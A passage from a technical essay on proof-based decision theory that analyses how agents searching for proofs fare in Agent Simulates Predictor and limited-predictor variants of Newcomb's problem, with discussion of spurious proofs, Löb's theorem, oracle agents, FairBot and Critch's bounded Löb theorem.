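    if a proof shorter than f(L) proves "A()≠a" for some action a: return a
    return the action with the highest proven payoff
```

Here f is a fixed function that grows fast, such as f(L) = 10^L. The diagonal rule now comes after the search for payoffs. The code contains a function instead of a fixed length, so the same agent can handle problems of very different difficulty. If it is offered the $100 cheque or the envelope whose contents depend on a million-step program, it keeps searching until it reaches the 50-million-symbol proof about the envelope, then takes the $200. But if no proof of any length establishes an action's payoff, the search never ends.

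Like Nesov's guard, this one excludes spurious payoffs by finding the proof of "A()≠a" that follows from a spurious payoff and the intended one together. The guard must therefore be long enough to include the proof of the intended payoff. With the $5 and $10 bills, suppose the first search stopped at a spurious proof that taking the $10 pays nothing. L would be at least the length of that proof, which is probably longer than the code of U(). A guard of 10^L would then easily be long enough to include the intended proof that taking the $10 bill pays $10.

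The guard has to be much longer than L because L may be shorter than one of the intended proofs. Suppose the spurious proof about the $10 takes 2,000 symbols, the intended proof about the $5 takes 2,500, and the intended proof about the $10 takes 5,000. The agent stops with L = 2,500. The proof of "A()≠10" takes about 2,000 + 5,000 + 200 = 7,200 symbols, so a guard of 2L would be too short to include it. A guard of 10^2,500 includes it, and the designer doesn't need to know the length of the intended proof about the $10.

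A reader asked whether f(L) = L+1 would be enough. It would catch any spurious proof that first shows the agent will not take an action and then deduces an absurd payoff, and the reader asked whether anyone knew of another kind. Slepnev agreed that L+1 should work in practice, but he wanted a faster function, partly for "psychological reassurance" and partly because it made the agent easier to prove things about. Another answer was that, with L+1, two conflicting payoffs for the same action could have proofs of nearly equal length, with no good reason to prefer the shorter. In Nesov's description, the agent takes the first argument it finds and must then "actively defend it against any close competition". The guard provides this defense because its presence in the code makes the competing proofs long.

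Slepnev said that the agent fails if spurious proofs are exponentially shorter than intended ones. With L = 5,000, for example, the guard checks proofs of up to 10^5,000 symbols, so it misses the intended proof if U() computes for 10^10,000 steps before it pays out the $10 and no shortcut exists. Slepnev thought it was probably possible to build a malicious problem of this kind but had not found one. The usual argument from Löb's theorem doesn't immediately give a spurious proof. It would have to show that an agent that finds a proof favouring the $5 then takes the $5, which requires showing that the guard finds no proof of "A()≠10". Proving that such a long search fails may require a proof much longer than L.

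The agent's success also depends on the world program's source code. U() takes no input, so it is logically equivalent to any program that returns the same number, even one that never calls A(). Replacing U() with an equivalent program may therefore break the argument that the agent succeeds. Slepnev accepted this, because an agent that treated all equivalent programs alike could not distinguish a world that pays $10 for a good choice from one that pays $10 whatever the agent chooses.

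The agent still loses in ASP because it keeps searching until it has proved a payoff for taking both boxes, and that proof requires finding out what is in the large box. Slepnev's follow-up post describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can prove that payoff without learning the predictor's verdict.

### A predictor that runs the agent

In the limited predictor problem, which Slepnev credits largely to Wei Dai, the predictor runs the agent's code and does not search for proofs. It stops after T steps, the simulation limit, and assumes that the agent will take both boxes if the code has not finished by then.

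```
def P():
    run A() for at most T steps
    return its output if it has finished, else 2

def U():
    large = 1000000 if P() == 1 else 0
    small = 1000 if A() == 2 else 0
    return large + small
```

The $1,001,000 payoff is now impossible, because the predictor fills the large box only after it has seen the agent's code return 1. If A() returns 2, the predictor either sees that output or runs out of time and assumes it, so the large box is empty and "A()=2 implies U()=1,000" has a short proof. Taking one box pays $1,000,000 if A() finishes within T steps and nothing otherwise. To prove that one box pays $1,000,000, the agent has to prove that if it returns 1, it does so within T steps.

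A program that immediately returns 1 gets the $1,000,000 for any reasonable T. When a reader asked what would count as a solution, Slepnev ruled this program out. He wanted a single agent that could also handle the problem if the numbers of the two actions were switched, or if the copy of the agent inside the world program had extra spaces and comments. He added that nobody had rigorously defined what it means to maximise the output of a program without inputs.

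Another reader pointed out that a very small T would defeat any agent that needs time to read the problem. Slepnev agreed that T could have a lower limit. He had at first expected to find an agent that would succeed for every T above some limit, but he found one only with the help of a halting oracle.

### With a halting oracle, the agent finishes quickly

The agent from *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* leaves all proof search to the oracle, which answers instantly. Slepnev lets the predictor run this agent step by step, including its oracle calls. With two actions and four conceivable payoffs, the agent queries the oracle at most ten times, twice for the diagonal rule and eight times about payoffs. Suppose writing a query, including the code of the world program, takes at most 2,000 steps. The agent then finishes within about 20,000 steps whatever the oracle answers, and its proof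 system can prove this limit from the code.

If T is 50,000, the system can prove that the predictor's run of the agent finishes. P() and A() then agree, and the agent has the same two intended proofs as in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. The agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000. If T is too small for the agent's run, the large box stays empty and the agent can get at most $1,000.

The same agent loses in ASP because the oracle can report the predictor's verdict. In the limited predictor problem, the predictor's run includes the agent's calls to the oracle, so simulation can prove neither P()'s verdict nor the agent's own action.

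### Exhaustive search fails when T is random

Without an oracle, the agent has to search for proofs itself, and the predictor counts every step of that search. Slepnev showed that the search takes too long for most values of T, even among large values.

This is because most large numbers are algorithmically random, which means that no program much shorter than their own digits can produce them. The number 2^1000 is an exception, because it has 302 digits but can be defined in six characters. There are 2^999 numbers with exactly 1,000 binary digits but fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one in 500 of these numbers can have a definition more than ten bits shorter than the number itself.

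Let T be one of the others, and suppose that we write programs and proofs in binary.

1. The code of P() has to define T. With the few instructions around that definition, the world program is at least 1,000 bits long.
2. A proof about the world program has to quote it, so the proof is at least 1,000 bits long too.
3. The agent goes through strings in order of length. Before it reaches the first string of 1,000 bits, it has examined all 2^1000 − 1 shorter ones.
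4. The largest number with 1,000 binary digits is 2^1000 − 1. Even at one step per string, the agent has used at least T steps.

The predictor stops before the agent examines any string long enough to be the proof it needs, so the large box stays empty and the agent can get at most $1,000.

Giving the predictor more time would not help the agent. Each random bit added to T roughly doubles the predictor's time, but it also doubles the number of strings the agent has to examine. A complete proof also contains much more than T. If T takes 1,000 bits and the rest of the proof takes 8,000, the search takes about 2^9,000 steps, which is 2^8,000 times as long as the predictor runs. Adding another 1,000 random bits to T would not change that ratio.

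The argument applies only to exhaustive search, because an agent that finds proofs faster might finish in time. How much faster a search could be is an old open question. *Automatability* (de Rezende, 2026), a talk on proof search, quotes a 1956 letter from Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann about a machine that decides whether a formula has a proof of length n. Gödel asked how fast the number of steps must grow with n for the best possible machine. If the number grew only as n², a search for a 9,000-bit proof would take about 81 million steps, and the 1,000-bit T would leave more than enough time. Most researchers expect that no machine is that fast, but nobody has proved it, and the question is closely tied to P versus NP.

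### Giving the world program a name

The second step of Slepnev's argument assumes that every proof contains a full copy of the world program. A proof language could instead have a symbol, w, for the program. "A()=1 implies w()=1,000,000" is then a short statement that contains none of T's digits. Slepnev and his readers did not discuss this possibility, so the analysis below is not theirs.

The symbol w needs a definition that says which program it stands for. The agent has the code of U() before it starts, so it can give this definition to its proof checker once, and the checker can look it up whenever a proof uses w. A longer T then adds to the work of checking each string but no longer multiplies the number of strings. If every proof had to include the definition, each would still contain T, and the search would be as long as before.

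The proof also needs some information about the size of T, though not all of its digits. To show that T is at least 2^9,999, it is enough to know that T has 10,000 binary digits, which the checker can confirm by counting them. Suppose that the intended proof takes 8,000 bits when it uses w:

| Random T | Search for payoffs if each proof quotes T | Search for payoffs if proofs use w |
|---|---|---|
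| 1,000 bits | About 2^9,000 strings, too many | About 2^8,000 strings, too many |
| 10,000 bits | About 2^18,000 strings, too many | About 2^8,000 strings, within T |

Slepnev's argument therefore no longer holds after the change of language. The 1,000-bit example still fails, but only because the rest of the proof is too long, and a larger random T can solve that. Nearly all of the exhaustive search in his argument goes to trying digits that the agent could have copied from the code.

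The table counts only the search for payoffs. An agent that then applies the diagonal rule up to 10^L, with L = 8,000, must examine about 2^(10^8,000) strings. A random T would need more than 10^8,000 bits to allow for that, and the agent would take correspondingly long to read it. Naming the world program makes random values of T manageable in principle, but the long guard makes them enormous.

### Success when T has a short definition

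In response to Slepnev's argument, one reader suggested a T of 3^^^3. This is Donald Knuth's arrow notation for a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below it. The number is far too large to write out in digits, but its definition takes five characters. Slepnev's third result concerns values of T like this one, which are enormous but can be defined in a proof with few symbols.

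The agent that succeeds here is a version of his agent without a preset bound, with one addition. Let g(L) be an upper limit on the number of steps A() takes if its search for payoffs ends at length L. The agent can calculate this limit from its own code and use it in its statements about payoffs. In outline:

```
def A():
    for L = 1, 2, 3, ...:
        search all proofs up to length L for statements of the form
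            "A()=a and runtime(A)<g(L) imply U()=u"
        stop when each action a has one
    if a proof shorter than f(L) proves
            "runtime(A)<g(L) implies A()≠a": return a
    return the action with the highest proven payoff
```

The guard needs the same condition on running time, because two conflicting payoffs now show only that the agent does not take the action within the limit. If T is at least g(L), the intended proof for taking one box is short:

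1. Assume that A()=1 and that A() takes fewer than g(L) steps.
2. T is at least g(L), as a comparison of their definitions shows.
3. The predictor's run of A() therefore finishes, and P() returns 1.
4. The large box contains $1,000,000, the agent does not take the small one, and U() returns 1,000,000.

The agent finds that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. After its guard finds nothing, it returns 1 before it has used g(L) steps. Returning 1 makes one of the first step's two assumptions true, and stopping before g(L) steps makes the other true.

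With f(L) = 10^L, the required T is extremely large. With an alphabet of 10 symbols, the search for payoffs examines about 10^L strings, but the guard examines strings up to length 10^L, of which there are about 10^(10^L). This makes g doubly exponential. Increasing L from 3 to 4 increases the number of strings the guard examines from about 10^1,000 to about 10^10,000.

L also has to include the definition of T. A definition of n characters makes L larger than n, so a T of only 10^(10^n) would be too small. Slepnev concludes that the agent succeeds when the predictor's code defines T by triple exponentials or a more compact notation. An expression such as 10^(10^x) can be large enough because x is itself written in decimal digits, so each further digit makes x about ten times as large. If the intended proof takes 9,000 symbols apart from the definition of T, the outcomes are:

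| Simulation limit T | Characters needed to define T | Does the agent finish in time? | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^1000 | 7 | No | $1,000 at most |
| A random number of 10,000 digits | About 10,000 | No | $1,000 at most |
| 10^(10^1000) | 12 | No | $1,000 at most |
| 10^(10^10000) | 13 | Yes | $1,000,000 |
| 3^^^3 | 5 | Yes | $1,000,000 |

Much of this demand comes from the fast-growing guard. A guard that is too long costs the agent $999,000 here, but it doesn't affect the payoff in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where nobody measures how long the agent takes. With f(L) = 3L, the agent would examine about 10^27,000 strings for L = 9,000, and a T of 10^(10^1000) would be more than enough. But that guard would protect the agent from a spurious proof only if the competing intended proof was not much longer. The designer has to trade protection against speed without knowing how much of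 either the problem will require.

### Does the agent have to mention its running time?

A reader asked Slepnev why the statements needed the clause about running time. The reader argued that any proof of "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000" would have to deal with the time limit anyway, and so expected the simpler agent, without the clause, to find the same answer. Slepnev replied that the question was whether the simpler agent would find such a proof at all. He said the reader might be right and called the matter "a little tricky".

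The reader then argued that the two kinds of statement are almost equivalent, since an agent that proves one can infer the other. Slepnev asked for the short proof of the version without the clause. The agent would have to prove that its own search ends soon enough, but the search ends only when it finds that proof. The reader tried to derive the search's end from a general limit on the agent's running time, but realized that an agent may easily prove a statement without being able to prove that it will do so. He conceded that the proof was "not obviously short".

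The bounded form of Löb's theorem, published four years later, suggests that the reader's first instinct was right. Take the agent without the clause, and let C be the statement "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000". Choose a length k sufficient for the proof about taking both boxes, and suppose T is at least g(k).

1. Suppose that C has a proof of length k or less. By length k, the agent then has a payoff for each action, so its search for payoffs ends by then.
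2. The agent finishes within g(k) steps, and therefore within T.
3. The predictor's run of A() finishes too, so P() and A() agree, and C is true.
4. The system can carry out these steps itself. If T's definition is short and k is large enough, the theorem gives a proof of C within k.

This argument is only a sketch, and it does not come from the discussion between Slepnev and the reader. Slepnev objected to several other arguments from Löb's theorem because the agent might find a different proof first. That objection does not apply here, because a different proof could only end the search sooner, and the agent would still finish within T. The advantage of the explicit clause is that the agent can find its proof without appealing to Löb's theorem.

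### Choosing how long to run

In 2010, Slepnev excluded worlds that measure how many steps the agent takes, because such a world can single out any given agent for punishment. The limited predictor problem allows some of these worlds back in. In them, the payoff can depend on both what the agent returns and how long it takes, but returning the same value earlier never reduces the payoff. Slepnev calls such problems "LPP-like". They include ordinary Newcomb's problem, where running time makes no difference.

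He saw the agent that reasons about g(L) as a first case of a program that could work out how the payoff depends on its running time or memory use, as well as on its output, and control all of these. If a world gave a bonus for running an even number of steps, such a program could count its steps and add one if the total would otherwise be odd. His agent can't do this, and doesn't need to in LPP-like problems, where there is never a reason to wait.

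In ASP, the predictor fills the box only if it can prove within N symbols that the agent takes one box. Suppose that N is 10,000 and T is a billion, and compare two programs that both take one box. The first counts to 10^100 and then returns 1. The second runs an obscure computation for a million steps and returns 1, and the shortest proof of this result is a full record of the run, which takes 50 million symbols. In the limited predictor problem, the first program finds an empty box and the second gets $1,000,000. In ASP, the first program gets the $1,000,000 even though it runs far longer, because the predictor can prove in a few lines what it returns, and the second finds an empty box because its proof is too long.

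## Stronger axioms against longer searches

In the 2011 formulation, the agent searches much longer than the predictor, but the predictor has an axiom that the agent lacks. The remedies so far change only the agent's search, not its axioms. In 2015, the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire posted two cases on an online research forum that show how much the axioms matter. In the first, the agent has the stronger axioms and the predictor has the longer search, and the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000. In the second, these advantages are swapped, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

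### PA, ZFC and a lemma

The weaker of the two proof systems is Peano arithmetic (PA), which describes only the natural numbers. The stronger is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC), the usual foundation for mathematics. ZFC can prove that the set of natural numbers satisfies every axiom of PA, and therefore that everything PA proves is true, whereas PA cannot prove even its own consistency.

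Both cases rely on one lemma. Let A() be a program that returns 1 or 2, and suppose ZFC has a short proof that A() finishes within t steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof of the statement "A()=1 if and only if PA proves A()=1". The proof has two halves:

1. If PA proves "A()=1", then A()=1, because PA is sound. ZFC can prove this.
2. If A()=1, then PA proves it, because the run of A() is finite and PA can write it out as a proof by simulation. ZFC can prove that this record exists without writing it out.

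The same argument works with 2 in place of 1.

LaVictoire puts the length of the ZFC proof at about log t, roughly the number of digits in t. When A() is a proof search, the digits of t alone may not fit within the agent's bound, so the proof has to use a short expression for t, such as 20^10000 for an alphabet of 20 symbols and a bound of 10,000.

The estimate that a proof by simulation takes about t² symbols comes from a comment correcting LaVictoire, who had treated the length of the record in PA as proportional to t. The commenter was unsure whether a fixed number of lines would always be enough to get from one state to the next, but expected the total to be polynomial in t anyway and called the point unimportant.

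The result doesn't depend on it. In both of LaVictoire's cases, the party that needs the record searches without a length bound, and the other party only has to prove that the record exists. A finite bound on the longer search would have to be larger, but the agent's running time is already about 20^M, so squaring it has the same effect as doubling M.

### When the agent can trust the predictor

In the first case, the predictor searches for proofs in PA with no length bound. The agent searches for proofs in ZFC up to length M, trying the highest payoff first. The world program is the same as in ASP.

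```
def P():
    go through all proofs in PA, in order of length
    return 1 at a proof of "A()=1", or 2 at a proof of "A()=2"
```

def A():
    for u in (1001000, 1000000, 1000, 0):
        for a in (1, 2):
            if a ZFC proof of length M or less proves "A()=a implies U()=u": return a
    return 2
```

A() always finishes, so PA has a record of its run and P() finishes too. By the lemma, ZFC has a short proof that P() and A() return the same value. It therefore has short proofs that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and that taking both pays $1,000. Suppose that M is large enough for these proofs and that ZFC is consistent. The agent's passes then go as follows:

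- **$1,001,000:** If the agent found a proof that some action pays this much, it would take that action. ZFC could then prove by simulation that the agent takes it, and hence that U() returns 1,001,000. But ZFC also proves that U() returns 1,000,000 or 1,000, which would be a contradiction. The agent therefore finds no such proof for either action.
- **$1,000,000:** The agent finds the short proof for one box and takes that box.
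- **$1,000 and $0:** The agent has already decided, so these passes never run.

The predictor eventually reaches the record of the agent's run, which proves "A()=1", and fills the large box.

The agent succeeds without proving what the predictor will output. If it had a proof of "P()=1" somewhat shorter than M, it could combine this with the proof that P() and A() agree to derive "A()=1". It could then prove that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, so it would take both, making "A()=1" false. A sound system therefore has no such proof of the predictor's output, just as it has no such proof of the agent's own action. Nesov's plan for ASP needed a separate safeguard to stop the agent from proving the predictor's output, but for an agent that can prove the predictor right, the rule for comparing payoffs already prevents this.

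PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent would be enough for the agent in this case, so it does not need ZFC. If PA proved "A()=1" about an agent that returns 2, it would also prove "A()=2" by simulation. PA would then be inconsistent, which the added axiom rules out.

### When the agent simulates the predictor

In the second case, the agent uses PA with no length bound, and the predictor uses ZFC with bound N. The agent tries the four payoffs in the same order. The predictor stops at the first proof of "A()=1" or "A()=2" and fills or empties the box accordingly. If it finds neither, it leaves the box empty.

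An unbounded search that finds nothing never ends, so the agent needs an oracle to tell it when a search has failed. *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know* explains that an oracle for what PA can prove is as powerful as a halting oracle. It can be used to learn whether a program halts by asking whether PA proves that the program halts. The answer is reliable because PA is sound, and because simulating any program that halts gives a PA proof that it does.

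P() is now the program with a provable time limit, so the lemma applies to it. Whatever P() returns, PA proves that it does, and ZFC has a short proof of this fact. ZFC can then work through both possible verdicts:

| Payoff the agent tries | If P() returns 1 | If P() returns 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,001,000 | PA proves it for both boxes, and the agent takes both | No proof for either action |
| $1,000,000 | Not reached | No proof for either action |
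| $1,000 | Not reached | PA proves it for both boxes, and the agent takes both |
| $0 | Not reached | Not reached |

The proofs in the last column are missing because PA is sound. If PA proved that some action paid $1,000,000 or more, the agent would take that action and would have to receive that amount, but U() cannot return more than 1,000 when the large box is empty. Soundness also rules out a proof that taking one box pays $1,001,000 when the large box is full, or $1,000 when it is empty.

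The agent takes both boxes in either column. ZFC proves this without running either program, so the proof fits within N if N is large enough. The predictor finds the proof and leaves the large box empty, so the last column describes what happens, and the agent gets $1,000.

In the comments, Slepnev said that this case seemed very similar to his 2011 formulation, and LaVictoire agreed. But Slepnev's predictor had only an axiom that the agent's system was consistent, while this one can prove that it is sound. Consistency was enough for Slepnev because his agent was an ordinary program, but it would not be enough here, because PA could prove something false about an agent with an oracle and still be consistent.

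### Why more consistency axioms are not enough

A predictor could try to make up for this by assuming consistency repeatedly. Let PA+1 be PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, let PA+2 be PA+1 with the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. LaVictoire considered a payoff-first oracle agent that gains one consistency axiom after each failed search. He conjectured that a predictor with enough consistency axioms would always foresee what this agent does in simple problems, and that the agent would take the best action available, given that the predictor is right. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* refutes both conjectures, each with a small example.

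In the first example, action 2 pays $5. Action 1 pays $10 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes action 2, and nothing otherwise, so the $10 rewards the agent for surprising the predictor.

1. To prove that action 1 pays $10, the agent's system would have to prove that if the agent takes action 1, PA+100 proves that it takes action 2.
2. The agent would act on that proof and take action 1. PA+100 would then have proved something false, so soundness rules the proof out.
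3. The agent finds no better payoff than $5 and takes action 2.
4. PA+100 cannot prove this, because it cannot rule out that it is itself inconsistent. If it were, it would prove everything, including that the agent takes action 2. The agent's system could verify that proof, so the agent would expect $10 from action 1 and take it.

The predictor therefore makes no prediction about an agent whose choice we can work out in three steps. Replacing 100 with a larger number would not help, because no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

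The second example swaps the $10 and $0 payoffs, so action 1 now pays $10 unless PA+100 proves that the agent takes action 2. To expect the $10, the agent has to prove that PA+100 does not prove some statement, which amounts to proving that PA+100 is consistent. The agent's weaker system cannot do that, so the agent takes the $5. A program that always takes action 1 gets $10. The predictor predicts the agent's choice correctly, but the agent gets $5 less than that program because it cannot prove that the predictor would never make a false prediction about it.

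The post suggests strengthening the predictor in a different way, by giving it PA plus all true statements of a given level in the arithmetical hierarchy. This hierarchy classifies statements about numbers by how they combine "for every number" with "there is a number".

### The version with second-level oracles

Jessica Taylor thought of using a system of this kind to restate both of LaVictoire's cases without length bounds, and LaVictoire wrote up the idea. The system is PA+Π1, PA with every true Π1 statement added as an axiom. A Π1 statement is a claim that every number has some property, where a finite computation can check the property for any given number. One example is the consistency of PA, the claim that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA.

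A halting oracle can settle any Π1 statement by reporting whether a search for a counterexample ever stops. PA+Π1 is therefore like PA with a built-in halting oracle. Determining what PA+Π1 can prove requires a second-level oracle, which answers halting questions about programs that call an ordinary halting oracle.

The lemma now covers every statement that combines Π1 statements with "and", "or" and "not". ZFC proves that such a statement is true if and only if PA+Π1 proves it. Provability implies truth because ZFC proves that PA+Π1 is sound. Truth implies provability because each Π1 part is either true, and so an axiom of PA+Π1, or false, in which case PA+Π1 can disprove it with a counterexample.

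| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Halting oracle for ZFC | Second-level oracle for PA+Π1 |
| Predictor | Second-level oracle for PA+Π1 | Halting oracle for ZFC |
| What the agent's system proves | P() and A() agree | Which value P() returns |
| Result | One box, $1,000,000 | Both boxes, $1,000 |

Each payoff follows by the same derivation as before. A choice made with a halting oracle for ZFC depends only on which statements ZFC proves, and "ZFC does not prove φ" is a Π1 statement. The lemma therefore applies to the agent in the left column and to the predictor in the right column.

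Oracles remove the time limit t, the logarithms, the condition that M or N be large enough, and the dispute over the length of PA's record. The model is left with one party that has stronger axioms and another that has greater deductive reach. However, nobody can build either party, and a designer cannot use the model to work out how much longer one search must be than the other.

### Is distrust a reason to take both boxes?

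The defence of the 2011 agent is that it may be right to take both boxes because it cannot prove that the predictor's system is consistent. This defence also covers the second case, since PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent. LaVictoire granted this in a comment, but the lopsided conditionals still worried him, because PA proves that taking one box pays $0 without also proving that it pays $1,000,000.

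We can test the defence by removing the agent's distrust of the predictor's proofs. We give the agent ZFC and an unbounded search, and give the predictor PA and the bound N. The agent can now prove that everything the predictor proves is true, but it can still simulate the predictor.

1. Suppose that P() returns 1. The agent's system proves this, so it proves that both boxes pay $1,001,000, and the agent takes both.
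2. The predictor has then proved a false statement, "A()=1". PA is sound, so this cannot happen, and P() returns 2.
3. The agent proves that the large box is empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

So an agent with every reason to trust the predictor makes the same choice and gets the same payoff. Distrust may fairly describe the agent's position in LaVictoire's second case, but it does not explain the agent's choice.

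The lopsided conditionals are not a fault in themselves either, because the agent that succeeds in the first case also finds only one payoff for the action it rejects, $1,000 for taking both boxes. It derives that figure by assuming that it takes both boxes and working out how the predictor would respond. The agent that fails derives its $0 from a verdict it has already proved, which stays the same whatever the agent assumes about its own choice.

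| | The agent's search cannot reach the verdict | The agent's search reaches the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can prove the predictor right | One box, $1,000,000 | Both boxes, $1,000 |
| The agent cannot prove the predictor right | Depends on the predictor's rule | Both boxes, $1,000 |

### What this means for a cap

Capping M moves the agent from the right-hand column to the left, where it has no verdict to work from and needs another way to connect its choice with the contents of the box. A shorter search therefore helps only if the agent can also establish that the predictor is right about it, or at least right in the respect that matters to its decision.

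"The predictor is right" means that it predicts one box if the agent takes one, and both if the agent takes both. Against the 2011 predictor, which fills the box if any proof within N shows "A()=1", an agent whose run can be recorded within N needs only the first of these claims. It can prove that claim without trusting the predictor's axioms, because the record is a proof in any system that includes the agent's axioms.

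LaVictoire's predictor instead stops at the first proof of either action, so the agent must rule out the predictor finding a false proof of "A()=2" before it reaches the record. Even the first claim then depends on trusting the predictor's axioms.

A capped agent with the axioms of the 2011 formulation has no short proof that it can trust those axioms. This follows from Löb's theorem. The sketch below uses the claim that the predictor never wrongly proves "A()=1".

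1. Suppose that the agent's system has a proof, much shorter than M, of "if the predictor's system proves A()=1 within N, then A()=1".
2. The predictor's system has all the agent's axioms and one more, so any proof in the agent's system is also a proof in the predictor's.
3. The agent's system therefore has a proof, only slightly longer, of "if my own system proves A()=1 within N, then A()=1".
4. By the bounded form of Löb's theorem, if N is large enough, the agent's system has a fairly short proof of "A()=1" itself.
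5. From that proof the agent can derive that both boxes pay $1,001,000. It takes both, which makes "A()=1" false.

A sound system has no such proof. The same reasoning with "A()=2" shows that the agent cannot use a short proof to rule out the false proof that would mislead LaVictoire's predictor. The sketch does not exclude a proof of trust almost as long as M, because the proof in step 4 might then be too long for the agent to find.

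Step 2 of this argument fails for the agent with ZFC. A predictor that works in PA lacks most of the agent's axioms, so it may be unable to prove "A()=1" even if the agent can prove it in ZFC, and Löb's theorem does not apply. A designer could therefore give ZFC to the capped agent facing the 2011 predictor. ZFC also proves that PA with its consistency axiom is sound, so the agent could prove both claims about the predictor, whichever of the two rules the predictor follows.

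But ZFC does not widen the range of caps that work. N still has to be large enough for a record of the agent's run, which makes it exponentially larger than M. To prove "A()=1" without that record, the predictor would have to show that the agent's search finds no ZFC proof of a $1,001,000 payoff. That argument relies on the consistency of ZFC, which PA with its consistency axiom cannot prove. In ASP itself, N is much smaller than M, so a predictor with these weaker axioms can't fit the record within N or make the shorter argument, and it leaves the large box empty.

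## Searching only for proof that the box is full

A payoff-comparing agent whose search reaches the predictor's verdict takes both boxes, and stronger axioms do not change that. A simpler rule lets the agent learn a favourable verdict without acting against it. The agent searches for a proof that the predictor fills the large box, takes only that box if it finds one, and otherwise takes both. Its natural partner is a predictor that searches for a proof that the agent takes one box:

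```
def A():
    if a proof of length M or less proves "P()=1": return 1
    return 2

def P():
    if a proof of length N or less proves "A()=1": return 1
    return 2
```

Each program searches for a proof of a single statement and falls back on a default if it finds none. The agent never compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000. If its proof system is sound, it never ends up with nothing, because it gives up the small box only after proving that the large one is full.

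It is less obvious that the agent ever finds its proof. The agent searches for a proof about the predictor, which searches for a proof about the agent. From the code, it seems equally possible that both programs return 1 or that both return 2.

### FairBot

The same standoff arises in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the players are programs that can read each other's code. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) studies FairBot, a program that cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If Peano arithmetic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, a result the paper credits to Slepnev's unpublished 2012 draft.

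Let C1 be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and C2 the statement that the second one does.

1. The system proves from the code that if C2 is provable then C1 is true, and that if C1 is provable then C2 is true.
2. Suppose that "C1 and C2" is provable. Then C1 and C2 are each provable.
3. By step 1, both are true.
4. The system can carry out steps 2 and 3 itself, so it proves "if 'C1 and C2' is provable, then C1 and C2". By Löb's theorem, it proves "C1 and C2".

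A shorter proof exists for two identical programs, but LaVictoire and colleagues regard the identity as a "tidy logical accident" and prefer this one. Newcomb's problem requires this proof because A() and P() are different programs. If C1 is "A()=1" and C2 is "P()=1", the agent takes one box and the predictor fills it.

The two programs can use different axioms, as long as both systems include a common system in which the argument works. For example, a FairBot that uses Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent still cooperates with one that uses Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The 2011 predictor's extra axiom is therefore harmless here. The agent doesn't have to trust that axiom either, because "P()=1" means only that the predictor found a proof, whether or not the proof's conclusion is true.

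### Critch's bounded theorem

This FairBot can use proofs of any length, so no computer can run it. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* supplied a version with a limit on proof length. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what a FairBot with a very large limit does against itself. By his account, all of them, himself included, guessed wrong at first or gave an invalid argument. It is easy to assume, wrongly, that each program waits for the other until both searches run out.

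His theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k, and a computable function f. Suppose the system proves, for every k, "if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k)". Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For FairBot, p(k) is the statement that a FairBot with bound k cooperates with itself, and f(k) is k. The premise follows from the code, so FairBots with large enough bounds cooperate.

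The theorem places three conditions on the proof system:

- It can represent every computable function.
- It can write a number k in about log k symbols, as binary notation does. Textbook Peano arithmetic writes 5 as "SSSSS0", so a proof that mentioned a search's bound of k would already be longer than k.
- It allows abbreviations, so that a proof has to write out a long number only once.

The function f must also grow fast enough, at a rate that depends on how many symbols it takes to check a proof. Let E(k) be a length within which the system can prove that a given proof of k symbols exists. For every constant c, f(k) must exceed E(c log k) once k is large enough. Critch expects E(k) to be roughly proportional to k in practical theorem provers, so f would only have to outgrow every multiple of log k. If checking a proof of k symbols takes k² symbols, as in the earlier example, f has to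 outgrow every multiple of (log k)². FairBot uses f(k) = k, which grows much faster than either case requires.

The theorem gives no figure for the threshold, but its proof shows why a large bound is enough. The system proves the result once for all large k, and a few more lines apply it to a particular k. By Critch's estimate, if the general proof has n symbols, the proof for a particular k has about 2n + log k symbols plus a constant. With n = 4,000 and k = 10^100, that is about 8,300 symbols. The proof's length grows with the number of digits in k, so the search bound, which grows with k itself, eventually exceeds it.

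### How M and N must be related

Critch also proves that two FairBots with different bounds, m and n, cooperate if both bounds are above a threshold and each search gets an extra allowance that depends on the length of the opponent's code. The allowance is there because a proof that the two programs cooperate has to include both bounds. In his derivation, the proof's length is a constant plus 2 log m + log n.

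The predictor in ASP has a fixed N and no allowance. N must therefore cover the fixed part and whatever it takes to write M, and M must cover the fixed part and whatever it takes to write N. Neither bound has to exceed the other. Suppose that the fixed part is 9,000 symbols, the system writes numbers in binary, and N is 10,000:

| Agent's bound M | How A()'s code gives M | Length of the proof | Does it fit within N? |
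|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | In digits | 9,042 | Yes |
| 10^100 | In digits | 9,680 | Yes |
| 10^1000 | In digits | 15,658 | No |
| 10^10010 | In digits | 75,520 | No |
| 10^10010 | As the expression "10^10010" | About 9,030 | Yes |

With the toy predictor's figures, 10^10010 is large enough for the agent to simulate a predictor with N = 10,000, so the last row is a true case of ASP, and the agent gets $1,000,000. Critch's theorem assumes that the code spells out its bound in digits. The last row relies on extending the theorem to bounds with short definitions, which his proof system can also handle because it represents computable functions.

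A one-sided agent with an M this large behaves like a one-line program that runs P() and returns the result. The original agent could also simulate the predictor, but it then chose the action that paid more given the result.

### A one-sided predictor is not enough

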